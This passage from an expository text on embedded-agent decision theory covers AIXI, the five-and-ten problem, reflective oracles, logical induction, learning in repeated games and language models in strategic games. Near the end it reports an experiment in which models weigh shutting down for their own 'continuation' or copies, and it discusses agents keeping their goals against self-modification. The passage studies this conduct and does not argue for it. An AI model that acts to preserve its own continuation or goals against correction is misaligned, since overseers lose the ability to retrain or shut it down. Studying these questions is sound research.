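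AIXI also plans as if nothing could change the way it chooses. Suppose the courier earns 5 points for stopping at a garage for a service, during which mechanics will replace its program with one that always takes the back road. A courier that plans like AIXI assumes that it will still be making the choices afterwards, so it values every later trip at 80 points when each will be worth 70. It might avoid this mistake if it gave enough weight to the hypothesis that its controls stop working after a service. So it isn't obvious that a dualistic agent must fail here, though researchers have usually assumed such failures without proving them.

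Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, look for proofs about the most direct way to put AIXI into its own model, which is to treat its actions and observations as a single sequence produced by some unknown program. They call the resulting agent Joint AIXI and test its beliefs in a very simple environment, where at each step the agent outputs 0 or 1 and then observes the same digit.

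Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some sequences of actions, Joint AIXI's beliefs never settle on a pattern that a person would see almost at once. The probability that these beliefs give to the whole run of correct observations falls towards zero, while under ordinary AIXI's beliefs it stays above some fixed positive number. They also prove that Joint AIXI eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment in its class, whatever the actions are, if it rescales its probabilities for the next digit to add up to one at every step. Without rescaling, they can add up to less than one, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output.

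These results do not prove that Joint AIXI would fail in practice. An imaginary adversary chooses the harmful sequence of actions, which no computer program could generate. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so nobody knows whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. Nor does anyone know whether rescaling helps when the environment is partly random. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives another reason for doubt. Joint AIXI is probably harder to compute than the programs it considers, in which case the history it helps to produce may not fit any of its hypotheses.

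### Mistaking one's own guesses for evidence

When Joint AIXI acts, it gives more weight to the programs that would have produced that action, so it treats its own choice as evidence about the world. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show how treating actions as evidence in this way also causes errors in sequence models. These models, which include large language models, learn to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it.

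In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. If the model watches the expert open box 1, it should conclude that the prize is there. When the model acts in the expert's place, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of one half and chooses at random, say box 1. If it treats its own choice as evidence, as it did the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, even though its choice gave it no information about where the prize is.

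Seeing the result would correct this belief if the expert were infallible and every result conclusive, but the error can persist when the expert is less reliable and the results are noisy. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A model that imitates this expert starts with a probability of 0.2 that any given machine is the best. Suppose it plays machine 3. The table gives its probability that machine 3 is the best, calculated from these numbers.

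| | Own choice treated as evidence | Own choice not treated as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After choosing machine 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| If the machine then pays out | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| If it pays nothing | 0.33 | 0.08 |

In the first column, the model loses on machine 3 but then assigns a higher probability to that machine being the best. This is because an expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best, while a loss is only three times as likely if it is not. Each time the model plays machine 3 and loses, the odds favouring machine 3 over each other machine therefore double. After ten such losses in a row, the model would assign a probability of over 99 per cent to machine 3 being the best.

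Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for twenty rounds. When the model treated its choices as evidence, it settled mainly on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of these, it played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only 5 times. When it did not treat its choices as evidence, it tried more machines and was playing mostly the best one by the end of every run. Three runs only illustrate the difference, but the calculation above explains it.

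The remedy is to treat one's own actions as interventions. Let θ be the hidden fact (which machine is best), a the action and o the result. The two ways of updating are

as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The sign ∝ means one rescales the results to add up to one. The intervention leaves out P(a | θ), the chance that someone who knew θ would have acted this way, because the model acted without access to θ. The model can still learn from the effects of its action. Choosing actions by this rule is the same as Thompson sampling, which explores by acting on a randomly picked hypothesis.

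A language model can make the same mistake. Suppose someone asks a restaurant's chatbot what is on the menu, and the model guesses "cheeseburgers". The people who made such statements in its training text usually knew what was on the menu. If the model treats its own statement as it would treat theirs, it becomes more confident about the cheeseburgers and may repeat the claim even after the customer corrects it. The effect is small when the conversation contains plenty of other information about the menu. It could be large if developers add the model's output to its training data, because further training would then reinforce the model's biases.

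Neither a larger model nor more recordings of experts solves the problem. To leave out P(a | θ), the model has to know which items in the sequence are its own actions and what hidden facts the expert was relying on. Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the model acts first and the expert then reveals what they would have done at that point. The training rewards the model for giving the expert's action a high probability, and the model's own action only determines what happens next. This requires an expert available to respond to the model's mistakes. How to get the same result from recordings alone was an open problem when they wrote. Developers now also train language models on the results of the models' own attempts, which may supply some of the missing feedback, so we can't tell from the theory alone how badly a current system is affected.

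### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can also go wrong by using true statements about its own behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the program of its world, and it decides by looking for mathematical proofs.

1. Spend a fixed amount of time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes $5, it gets x, and if it takes $10, it gets y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
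2. If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, take $5.
3. Otherwise take $10.

The world's program gives the agent whichever bill it takes. We would expect the agent to prove that taking the $5 gets it 5 and taking the $10 gets it 10, and so to take the $10. But consider the following statement, S.

"If the agent takes $5, it gets 5, and if it takes $10, it gets 0."

S looks false, but in logic "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. Now suppose that S has a proof and the agent has time to find it.

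1. The search finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, line 2 of the program makes the agent take $5.
2. The agent gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent doesn't take $10. The second half of S therefore begins with a false condition, which makes it true.
4. Both halves are true, so S is true.

This argument shows only that S would be true if it had a proof. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if a system of mathematics can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, the system can also prove the statement itself. The agent's system can work through the four steps above because it has both programs, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. With enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

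An article in Inference explains why the theorem surprised logicians. The theorem implies that arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. One might expect arithmetic to prove this for every statement, since everything it proves is true if its axioms are sound.

No step in the agent's reasoning is false. Because the agent takes $5, "if it takes $10, it gets 0" is true, but only in the empty sense that "if it takes $10, it gets a million" is also true. The agent's mistake is to use such a statement to estimate what the $10 bill is worth. The proof is also self-fulfilling, like the prediction that sent the courier down the back road, because it leads the agent to take $5, and S would have been false if the agent had taken $10.

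An agent that stops searching before it reaches the proof of S goes to line 3 and takes the $10, while an agent with enough time to find it always takes the $5. Here extra computation turns a good choice into a foolish one, although the agent has no false beliefs and has considered both options.

The result depends partly on how lines 2 and 3 treat the two bills. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that checks shorter proofs first and acts on the first one that assigns a value to both bills. This agent takes the $10 because the sensible proof is very short. But if we replace the world's program with one that behaves identically and is much harder to analyse, the sensible proof becomes long, while the misleading one stays short because it doesn't have to trace how that program works. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* also gives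 a case against using proof length to identify what would really follow from an action.

### Adding some doubt

An agent that uses probabilities can still have this problem. It could estimate an action's value from what usually happens when it takes that action. But if it is certain that it will take $5, the probability of any result given that it takes $10 is 0/0, which is undefined.

A little doubt makes the probability defined but not necessarily sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 50 and the right path 100 to a working agent, but a damaged agent gets nothing. The agent calculates that going right is worth 0, since it goes right only when it is damaged. It keeps going left, and if it ever goes right, the result confirms its estimate.

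The agent can do better by exploring, for example by taking a random path 1 per cent of the time. It must not be able to tell beforehand when it is about to explore, or it may treat exploring as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One way to ensure this is to use D's contrariness, with a rule that makes the agent do something else whenever it is too sure what it will do. Exploring risks the irreversible mistakes that Cohen and colleagues analysed. It can also mislead the agent when other people can predict what the agent will do. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. A single random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it. If the agent learned from this to steal as a policy, the interviewer would foresee the thefts and not hire it.

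Demski and Garrabrant don't expect intelligent machines to have trouble choosing a $10 bill over a $5 bill. People know that they will take the $10 and can still see that taking the $5 would be worse. The example matters because decision theory tells an agent to compare what would happen if it took each action, and we don't have a satisfactory account of what that comparison means for an agent that can work out which action it will take.

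### Reflective oracles

The diagonal argument assumes that the predictor gives a definite answer. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the argument by allowing the predictor to answer some questions at random. Its oracle is an imaginary device that any program can consult, including the programs it is asked about. Each question consists of a program that outputs 0 or 1 and a probability p. The oracle answers 1 if the program's probability of outputting 1 is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer.

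One version of D asks the oracle whether D will output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, D outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below one half, D would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer 1. If q were above one half, the oracle would always have to answer 0. Both cases contradict the assumed value of q, so q must be 1/2. D then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is free to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can satisfy these rules for all such questions at once.

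An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Let u₅ and u₁₀ be the utilities of taking the $5 and the $10, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks whether a coin that comes up 1 with probability

(u₁₀ − u₅ + 1)/2

does so more than half the time. If u₁₀ is 1 and u₅ is 0.5, the probability is 0.75, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent takes the $10. This works even if calculating the utilities involves predicting other agents that are consulting the same oracle, because none of them has to simulate the others.

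The agent gets the five-and-ten problem right because its designers give it a model of the world that takes the agent's action as an input, which the proof-searching agent lacked. The model yields a payoff for either bill, regardless of which one the agent will take. The oracle solves the problem of predicting oneself, but the designers settle in advance what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise.

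Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor used reflective oracles to build a version of AIXI that can include agents like itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They also point out that a program can approximate some of these oracles with answers that eventually settle, although one can't generally tell when they have. The agent still needs unlimited computing power, and it is unclear how it would reason about improving itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) raises the further difficulty that the theory requires all the agents to consult the same oracle, an assumption that is hard to justify in the real world.

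### Logical induction

A real agent can't work out everything that follows from what it knows. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this, because it requires a probability of 1 for every logical truth. An agent that knew its own program and everything about its situation would therefore have to be certain of its action before it had finished deciding. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) proposes a standard for agents that are still thinking.

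"Logical Induction" treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. For each mathematical claim there is a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, so at a probability of 0.3, anyone can buy or sell the share for 30 cents. If the prices of a claim and its negation don't add up to $1, a trader can profit from a Dutch bet without understanding the claim, as with the courier's tickets on light traffic and jams. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices, revised every day, that no efficient trading program can exploit for unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss. A program is efficient, roughly, if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

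This relaxes the older requirement that nobody should be able to sell the agent a set of bets that is certain to lose. Meeting that requirement would require an agent to know every logical fact a bookmaker might know. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a computer can meet the weaker one. Their algorithm simulates a growing collection of traders and each day looks for prices at which their combined trades would make almost no profit however the claims turned out. Such prices always exist because the traders have to adjust their orders gradually as prices change and can't suddenly switch from buying to selling.

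A logical inductor learns patterns long before it can prove them. If nobody has an efficient way to predict the distant digits of π, the inductor eventually gives each possible digit a probability of about 10 per cent. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that philosophers and mathematicians have wanted in such a reasoner, including calibration and knowledge of its own beliefs. They designed the method to have only two of these, being computable and being hard to exploit, and proved that the other ten follow.

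The method also handles a form of the diagonal argument, which uses the claim "on day n, the price of this claim will be below 80 cents". If the price will be below 80 cents, the claim is true, so traders buy until the price rises. If the price will be 80 cents or more, the claim is false, so they sell. Over a series of such daily claims, the prices get so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side of it they will fall on. The agent can't know whether such a claim is true, but it ends up giving it a reasonable probability. More generally, it learns to predict its own probabilities and to expect its later beliefs to be more reliable than its present ones.

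These guarantees hold only in the long run. The algorithm is extremely slow, and there is no general way to compute how long it will take to learn a given pattern. Its answer to a particular question on a particular day could therefore be badly wrong. It also can't focus its computation on the questions that matter for a decision.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes how the five-and-ten problem returns when an agent uses a logical inductor to choose its actions. Suppose the agent values each bill by the price of a conditional bet, which is called off if the agent takes the other bill. A trader with most of the market's money bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5 bill and nothing if it takes the $10 bill. At the resulting prices, the agent takes the $5. The trader's bet about the $5 is correct and its bet about the $10 is called off, so it loses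 no money and can do the same the next day. No other trader has enough money to move the price, and more time does not help, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never tests the false bet.

If the agent sometimes took the $10 at random, the trader would lose money on those days. But, as with the security guard, an action taken at random may have different consequences from the same action taken as a policy. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest, without proof, that a logical inductor's beliefs about the alternatives may well be sensible before it has worked out what the agent will do. Once it has ruled an action out, the probabilities it assigns to that action's consequences need not be reasonable.

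## Mistaken beliefs about other agents

An agent may have to predict others that are trying to predict it. When the traffic service warns of a jam on the motorway, all the couriers hear it. If the others all turn off onto the back road, that road will jam and the motorway will clear, so perhaps the courier should stay on the motorway. But if the others reason the same way, they will stay too, and the back road will be the better choice. Each step of reasoning reverses the conclusion of the one before, and there is no obvious place to stop.

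Game theorists usually stop this regress by assuming a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match and player 2 wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random with equal chances, because an opponent could exploit a player who favoured one side.

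In an equilibrium, the players' beliefs are already consistent with one another, but the concept does not explain how the players came to hold them. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* points out that a player whose opponent usually chooses rock in rock, paper, scissors has good reason to play paper, even though the equilibrium strategy is to randomise. Economists have therefore asked whether players who start with different beliefs would reach an equilibrium by learning.

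### A grain of truth

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave conditions under which players in an infinitely repeated game learn to predict one another. The players know the game, and each starts with a prior over the others' possible strategies, where a strategy specifies what to do after every possible history of play. Every prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using. This is the condition behind the merging of opinions, applied to beliefs about other players. Each player then updates by Bayes' rule and plays a best response. Under these conditions, play also comes arbitrarily close to that of a Nash equilibrium.

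The condition is hard to meet because the other players are learning too. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which it holds. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and each considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect for ever", where t can be any number or infinity. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is another of the same kind. For instance, a player who is sure that the partner will defect from round 20 does best to defect from round 19. Each player's prior therefore includes the strategy the other actually uses, and the players end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever.

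This no longer holds if we add one more strategy, tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. A player stuck in mutual defection might now want to try cooperating once, in case the partner copies it. No strategy on the enlarged list does that, so a partner who considers only those strategies has no hypothesis that fits the best response. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because an agent that can learn any strategy on a list usually has to be more powerful than the strategies on it.

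### Why prediction and good play can conflict

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that the difficulty arises in many repeated games. In his setup, each player has a list of plausible strategies and can learn to predict any strategy on the other's list. The lists must be neutral, which means roughly that both players draw them up by the same criteria, payoffs don't affect what goes on them, and a trivial change to a strategy, such as swapping two actions, never takes it off the list. If a list includes randomised strategies, it must also include some simpler ones that don't randomise. Two examples of neutral lists are all strategies that look back at most ten rounds and all strategies that fit in a finite computer program.

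Nachbar explained the argument informally in a 1996 draft. It can be illustrated with matching pennies, a game in which the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1.

1. Take any strategy s on player 1's list that doesn't randomise. Player 2 could work out what s will do next and show the other side, winning every round. Call this strategy s′. It is a trivial variant of s, so it is on player 2's list.
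2. Player 1 could average 0 by tossing the coin. So s can be a best response only if player 1 is convinced that player 2 won't play s′.
3. Player 1 is then so convinced that, if player 2 does play s′, no amount of evidence will teach player 1 to predict it.

Randomising doesn't solve this problem, because a randomised strategy is a best response only if every unrandomised strategy it mixes is also a best response. No neutral list allows the players to learn to predict every strategy on it and also find their own best strategies on it. A longer list doesn't help either. A player who can learn to predict every opponent with a ten-round memory will want a strategy that looks back more than ten rounds, and an opponent who considers only ten-round strategies won't anticipate it.

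Nachbar claimed only that an open-minded prior can't guarantee that learning succeeds. He generalised the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003). Norman replied in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (2022) that players need to predict only optimal play, not every strategy on a list. He showed that they can do this in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, in which players gain by choosing compatible actions.

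In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) reached a negative result without restricting the players' priors or methods of learning. Their players, A and B, play matching pennies every day for prizes such as ice cream and crisps, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize. In a simplified version, B wins a coke (worth 2 to her) if A shows heads and she shows tails, and a bag of crisps (worth 1) if A shows tails and she shows heads. She gets nothing if the coins match.

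If B thinks A will show heads with probability p, then tails is worth 2p to her and heads is worth 1 − p. She is indifferent only if p is exactly 1/3. At p = 0.34, tails is worth 0.68 and heads 0.66, so she shows tails for certain. After any number of days, she could have seen only finitely many histories, so she could be making only finitely many predictions. If the prize values come from a continuous range, the probability that any of these predictions makes her exactly indifferent is zero. The same is true of A, so neither ever randomizes. If both predicted well, each would be nearly sure what the other was about to do, and whoever was about to lose would switch. Therefore, at least one of them must be predicting badly.

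That argument assumes the players care only about today's prize, but Foster and Young prove a similar theorem for players who plan ahead. The published version of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* states that prediction fails a positive fraction of the time. An outsider might still see a regular pattern. If each player assumes the other will choose heads as often as in the past, and responds to that expectation, the long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium, although neither player ever learns to predict the next move.

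More computation doesn't help these players, and exact optimisation is part of their problem. If B tossed a coin when her options were worth 0.68 and 0.66, she would lose only 0.01 on average, and A could then correctly predict the probabilities of her next move.

### Agents that can model their equals

Leike and colleagues found a large list of strategies that contains the best responses of the players who use it. It consists of every strategy a program can carry out with the help of a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that consult it. The list includes every computable strategy and the best responses to a wide range of priors over the list itself. Two equally powerful agents can therefore each have a grain of truth about the other, meaning that each assigns some probability to the other's actual strategy.

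*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* explains how this avoids the negative results. Nachbar's result requires every randomised strategy on a list to have an unrandomised counterpart there, and some strategies on this list have none. One of them uses the oracle in round t to find out what the t-th program would do, then does the opposite. Any unrandomised strategy on the list is one of those programs, so in at least one round it makes a move that the strategy using the oracle never would. Foster and Young's argument fails because the payoffs can't take arbitrary values. The oracle can also influence the players' predictions enough to make two options worth exactly the same, which gives the players a reason to randomise.

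Even a grain of truth is not enough if the players don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues imagine a game of matching pennies in which one player repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the rounds against another who always shows heads. The first player could win every round by always showing heads, and the second could win every round against the first's current routine by repeating tails, tails, heads. But each has a dogmatic prior under which departing from its own routine would probably mean getting nothing forever, so neither tries. Thompson sampling solves this problem because its randomness makes the players explore. If all of them use it, the probability that a given player is within any chosen margin of a best response tends to 1, though they still don't learn what would happen in situations they never reach.

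Kalai and Lehrer's original problem concerns Bayesian players in a known repeated game. The 2025 extension found that the 2016 paper had not fully solved this problem, and supplied a proof. The extension also covers agents that are unsure of their own strategy and predict their future moves instead of planning them.

Neither version could run exactly on a real computer. To approximate the oracle, a program builds a table of answers to the first k questions, accurate to one part in 2^k. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps to check that the answers are consistent. It then adds another question, and goes back if it can't extend the table consistently. With ten questions, there are about 10^30 possible tables.

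### Two agents that both expect to win

Mistaken beliefs about a rival can be harmful in a single encounter, even without any regress. In a simple model, two agents contest a prize worth 1. They can agree to divide it or fight for all of it, and a fight reduces each agent's payoff by 0.1. The political scientist James Fearon analysed war with a model of this kind.

Suppose two agents can divide a prize worth 1 or fight over it, and a fight would lose each of them 0.1 whoever wins. Agent A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, so it values a fight at 0.6 and won't accept a smaller share. Agent B puts its own chance at 0.6, so it won't accept less than 0.5. These demands add up to 1.1, so no division satisfies both, and they fight. If A's true chance is 0.55 and B's is 0.45, the fight is worth only 0.45 to A and 0.35 to B. Each would have been 0.1 better off dividing the prize in proportion to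 their true chances.

In general, if the agents rate their own chances at p and q and a fight costs each of them c, a division exists when

p + q − 1 ≤ 2c.

The left side is their combined overconfidence, and the right side is the total cost of fighting. Here the overconfidence is 0.3 and the cost is 0.2.

More skill at fighting doesn't help the agents avoid a fight and can make one more likely. If both improve equally, their true chances of winning stay the same, but an agent that notices its own progress but not its rival's will raise its estimate and demand more. Skill that reduces the losses from fighting also leaves less room for error. If each agent would lose 0.05 by fighting, any combined overconfidence above 0.1 leads to a fight. Getting better at judging their chances does help. If both agents halve their errors, their estimates fall to 0.625 and 0.525 and their demands to 0.525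 and 0.425, which add up to 0.95, so they can agree.

Shared evidence has a similar effect. Suppose each agent gives its initial opinion the weight of 20 past contests, as if A had seen itself win 14 of them and B had seen A win 8. They then watch n practice contests together, of which A wins w. A rates its chance at (14 + w)/(20 + n), while B rates A's chance at (8 + w)/(20 + n). Their estimates differ by 6/(20 + n), however many practice contests A wins. Ten contests reduce the difference to 0.2, which is just small enough to make an agreement possible. If fighting cost only 0.05 each, they would need 40 contests.

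This calculation assumes that both agents learn the same thing from the practice. An agent certain of its own ability might blame each defeat on the weather, as the overconfident courier blamed the warehouse crew.

The agents can't rely on each other's stated estimates, because each gains by exaggerating. If A believes that B will fight over any offer below 0.5, A will concede at least 0.5, so B has a reason to claim a 0.6 chance of winning even if it privately thinks 0.45. Verification can expose the exaggeration, for example if A inspects B's equipment, but the two may still honestly disagree about what the equipment can do. B may also refuse an inspection that would show A where to attack.

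### False beliefs that pay

B does better against an accurate rival if it sincerely overrates itself. The table shows each agent's average result, assuming that they know each other's demands and equally share whatever remains after both demands are met.

| | B accurate (0.45) | B overconfident (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| A accurate (0.55) | A 0.55, B 0.45 | A 0.475, B 0.525 |
| A overconfident (0.7) | A 0.625, B 0.375 | Fight: A 0.45, B 0.35 |

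When only B is overconfident, it demands 0.5 and A demands 0.45. They split the remaining 0.05, so B gets 0.525 instead of 0.45. B's belief is self-confirming because the two never fight, so B sees no evidence against it. If B corrected the belief and A learned of the correction, B's share would fall by 0.075.

The false belief helps its holder only because A knows about it and gives way. Against an overconfident rival, either agent does better with an accurate belief, because conceding a little is better than fighting. Overconfidence would therefore lose its advantage as it spread through a population where agents meet at random. An accurate agent could get the same 0.525 if it could credibly commit to refusing less than 0.5.

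### When better reasoning lowers everyone's payoff

In the experiment by Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues, each match of the prisoner's dilemma ended after a random number of rounds. Suppose instead that two players face the same payoffs but know they will play exactly ten rounds. Each player gets 48 a round if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 50 and the other gets 12.

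In the tenth round there is no future cooperation to protect, so each player does better by defecting. Both can foresee this in the ninth round, and nothing they do then will change the tenth, so they should defect in the ninth too. The same argument, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Two players who apply it to every round earn 250 each, while two who never think about the ending earn 480 each.

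If both players think only two steps back, they defect in the last two rounds and earn 434. Every further step that both take lowers each player's earnings by 23. But a player who goes one step further than the partner gains 2, while the partner loses 36. Each player therefore has a reason to take the next step, although both would be better off if neither could. Neither player acts foolishly, because each makes the best move available given what the other will do.

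A player can, however, be too sure that the partner reasons this way. Suppose there is a probability p that the partner will cooperate until someone defects, and otherwise the partner will defect throughout. Consider a player who cooperates in round 1, continues only if the partner did too, and defects in round 10. This earns 482 from the first kind of partner and 237 from the second. Defecting throughout earns 275 and 250. Cooperating first is therefore better if

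207p > 13(1 − p),

which is true when p is above about 6 per cent. A clever agent that assumes everyone else is equally clever will defect from the start and lose a good deal if it is wrong.

Limited memory can also preserve cooperation. The mathematician Abraham Neyman showed this in 1985 for players that are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. A machine with nine states can't cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. While its partner cooperates, each state always leads to the same next state, so by the tenth round the machine must have returned to an earlier state and must repeat what it did then. If its partner cooperates until it sees a defection and then always defects, which takes only two states, the machine gains 2 by defecting but loses at least 23 afterwards. Cooperating throughout is therefore an equilibrium. With a tenth state, each machine could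 count to the last round and defect there, and cooperation would begin to break down.

Better reasoning doesn't always have this effect. In an experiment by Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues, when players couldn't foresee the last round, the more consistent ones cooperated more and earned more.

### Language models as players

Experiments with number-guessing games show how deeply language models reason about other players. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If they all guess 33, the best guess is 22, and so on down to the equilibrium at 0.

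*Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which Alekseenko, Dagaev, Paklina and Parshakov gave sixteen versions of the game to Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of GPT-4o. They collected 50 answers from each model for each version and compared them with earlier results from people. When the target was two thirds of the average, people's guesses averaged 36.73, and the models' averages ranged from 2.80 to 22.24. When the target was half the average, people's guesses averaged about 27, Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 12.72 and Llama's averaged 2.00.

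A lower guess reflects more steps of reasoning, but not necessarily better beliefs about the other players. In a large group of people like those in the earlier experiments, the winning number would have been about 24.5 in the first game and 13.5 in the second. All five models' averages were too low in the first game. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 would have been nearly right, but Llama's guess of 2 would have been as far off as a guess of 25. Llama's low guess would have made more sense against copies of itself. Larger models in the Llama family, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, guessed closer to 0. A larger model could therefore do worse against ordinary people if it didn't allow for how they think.

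The models guessed higher when researchers told them to act as someone who is angry or reflects little, and real people in those states also guess higher. This suggests that the models had some information about how less sophisticated players behave, though they may not have used it without such a prompt.

With only two players and a target of two thirds of the average, a player needs no beliefs about the opponent. If the guesses are a and b, with a below b, the target is (a + b)/3. The lower guess misses it by |b − 2a|/3 and the higher by (2b − a)/3, which is always more. The lower number therefore always wins, and a guess of 0 can't lose. Game theorists call this a weakly dominant strategy, because it is never worse than any alternative and sometimes better. The models chose low numbers, but the researchers found no correct account of why 0 is dominant in any of the models' explanations,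 which reasoned about what the opponent would probably do. Stronger models have since replaced all five and may not share this oversight.

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tested the newer models GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in a simulated economy. Each model earned credits by doing tasks and paid 10 credits a round to keep running. It chose between packages that gave different numbers of credits to itself and to another model, and sometimes the choice determined which of the two would shut down. The researchers varied what the model knew about the other one, such as whether it had the same weights or similar goals. They did not compare stronger and weaker reasoners, and they warn that changing the framing can dramatically alter these models' behaviour.

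In the ordinary version, GPT-5.6 Sol valued another model's credits as highly as its own if the other was its "continuation" or "fork", or had similar goals. The descriptions of a continuation and a fork differed only in that word, yet Sol was usually willing to shut down to give a continuation 10,000 more credits and almost never willing to do so for a fork. When it learned that future partners would see its choices, it became more generous with credits and tasks, as one would expect of an agent concerned about its reputation.

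In another version, the models were told that they were in an evaluation that would run many times, and that success would be measured by the average number of credits a model obtained. This gives a model a reason to cooperate with its copies, since they are likely to choose as it does. In one pair of packages, the first gave 1 credit to the chooser and none to the other model, while the second gave none to the chooser and 100 to the other. If copies of a model face each other and take each role equally often, they average 0.5 credits by always choosing the first package and 50 by always choosing the second.

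GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became less cooperative in this version, even towards copies. Perrault and Wilder conclude that neither model's cooperation came from being able to predict what its copies would do. The models may instead have read the instruction as a request to maximise their own credits in the current round. Claude Fable 5.1 had been generous to nearly everyone in the ordinary version, but now valued credits for its own continuation or fork more than credits for other models. It also became more willing to let a copy of itself shut down in exchange for credits.

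## Correcting and modifying oneself with imperfect judgement

An agent that can rewrite its own program has to predict its future self as well as its rivals, but it can also design that future self. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to use this power to remove their own weaknesses. However, an agent has to choose the changes with its current judgement, which may be what needs correcting.

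### Keeping one's goals

Suppose the courier program could replace itself with one whose goal is to deliver as few parcels as possible. The new program might be very good at this, but the swap would be a terrible action judged by the courier's present goal. Omohundro's argument for goal preservation is that an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future versions share it, so a rational agent will avoid changing it.

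*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that this conclusion is false. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. Before the swap, the courier still had its old goal and was pursuing it. After the swap, it no longer had that goal, so it had no instrumental reason to deliver parcels and wasn't neglecting a goal of its own. On this view, keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but abandoning one isn't instrumentally irrational.

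The swap is itself an action, however, and the courier takes it while it still wants deliveries. An agent that maximises expected utility uses its current utility function to compare the swap with leaving its program alone, and the swap scores lower. The swap is therefore foolish if we judge an action by the goals the agent had when it acted. This means the timing argument works better against the weak rule "never neglect a goal you have" than against expected utility.

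### When the option to self-modify is harmless

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the goal-preservation argument into a theorem. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy it will follow at the next step. The agent can keep its current policy or pick any other policy that has a name, such as any computer program. Self-modification carries no reward or penalty of its own.

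The result depends on how the agent values the future, and the theory compares three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Judges future results by | Assumes that future choices will follow | Use of the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Its present or its future policy | Adopts a goal that every outcome satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Is indifferent, so may damage itself by accident |
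| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its future policy | Makes only harmless changes |

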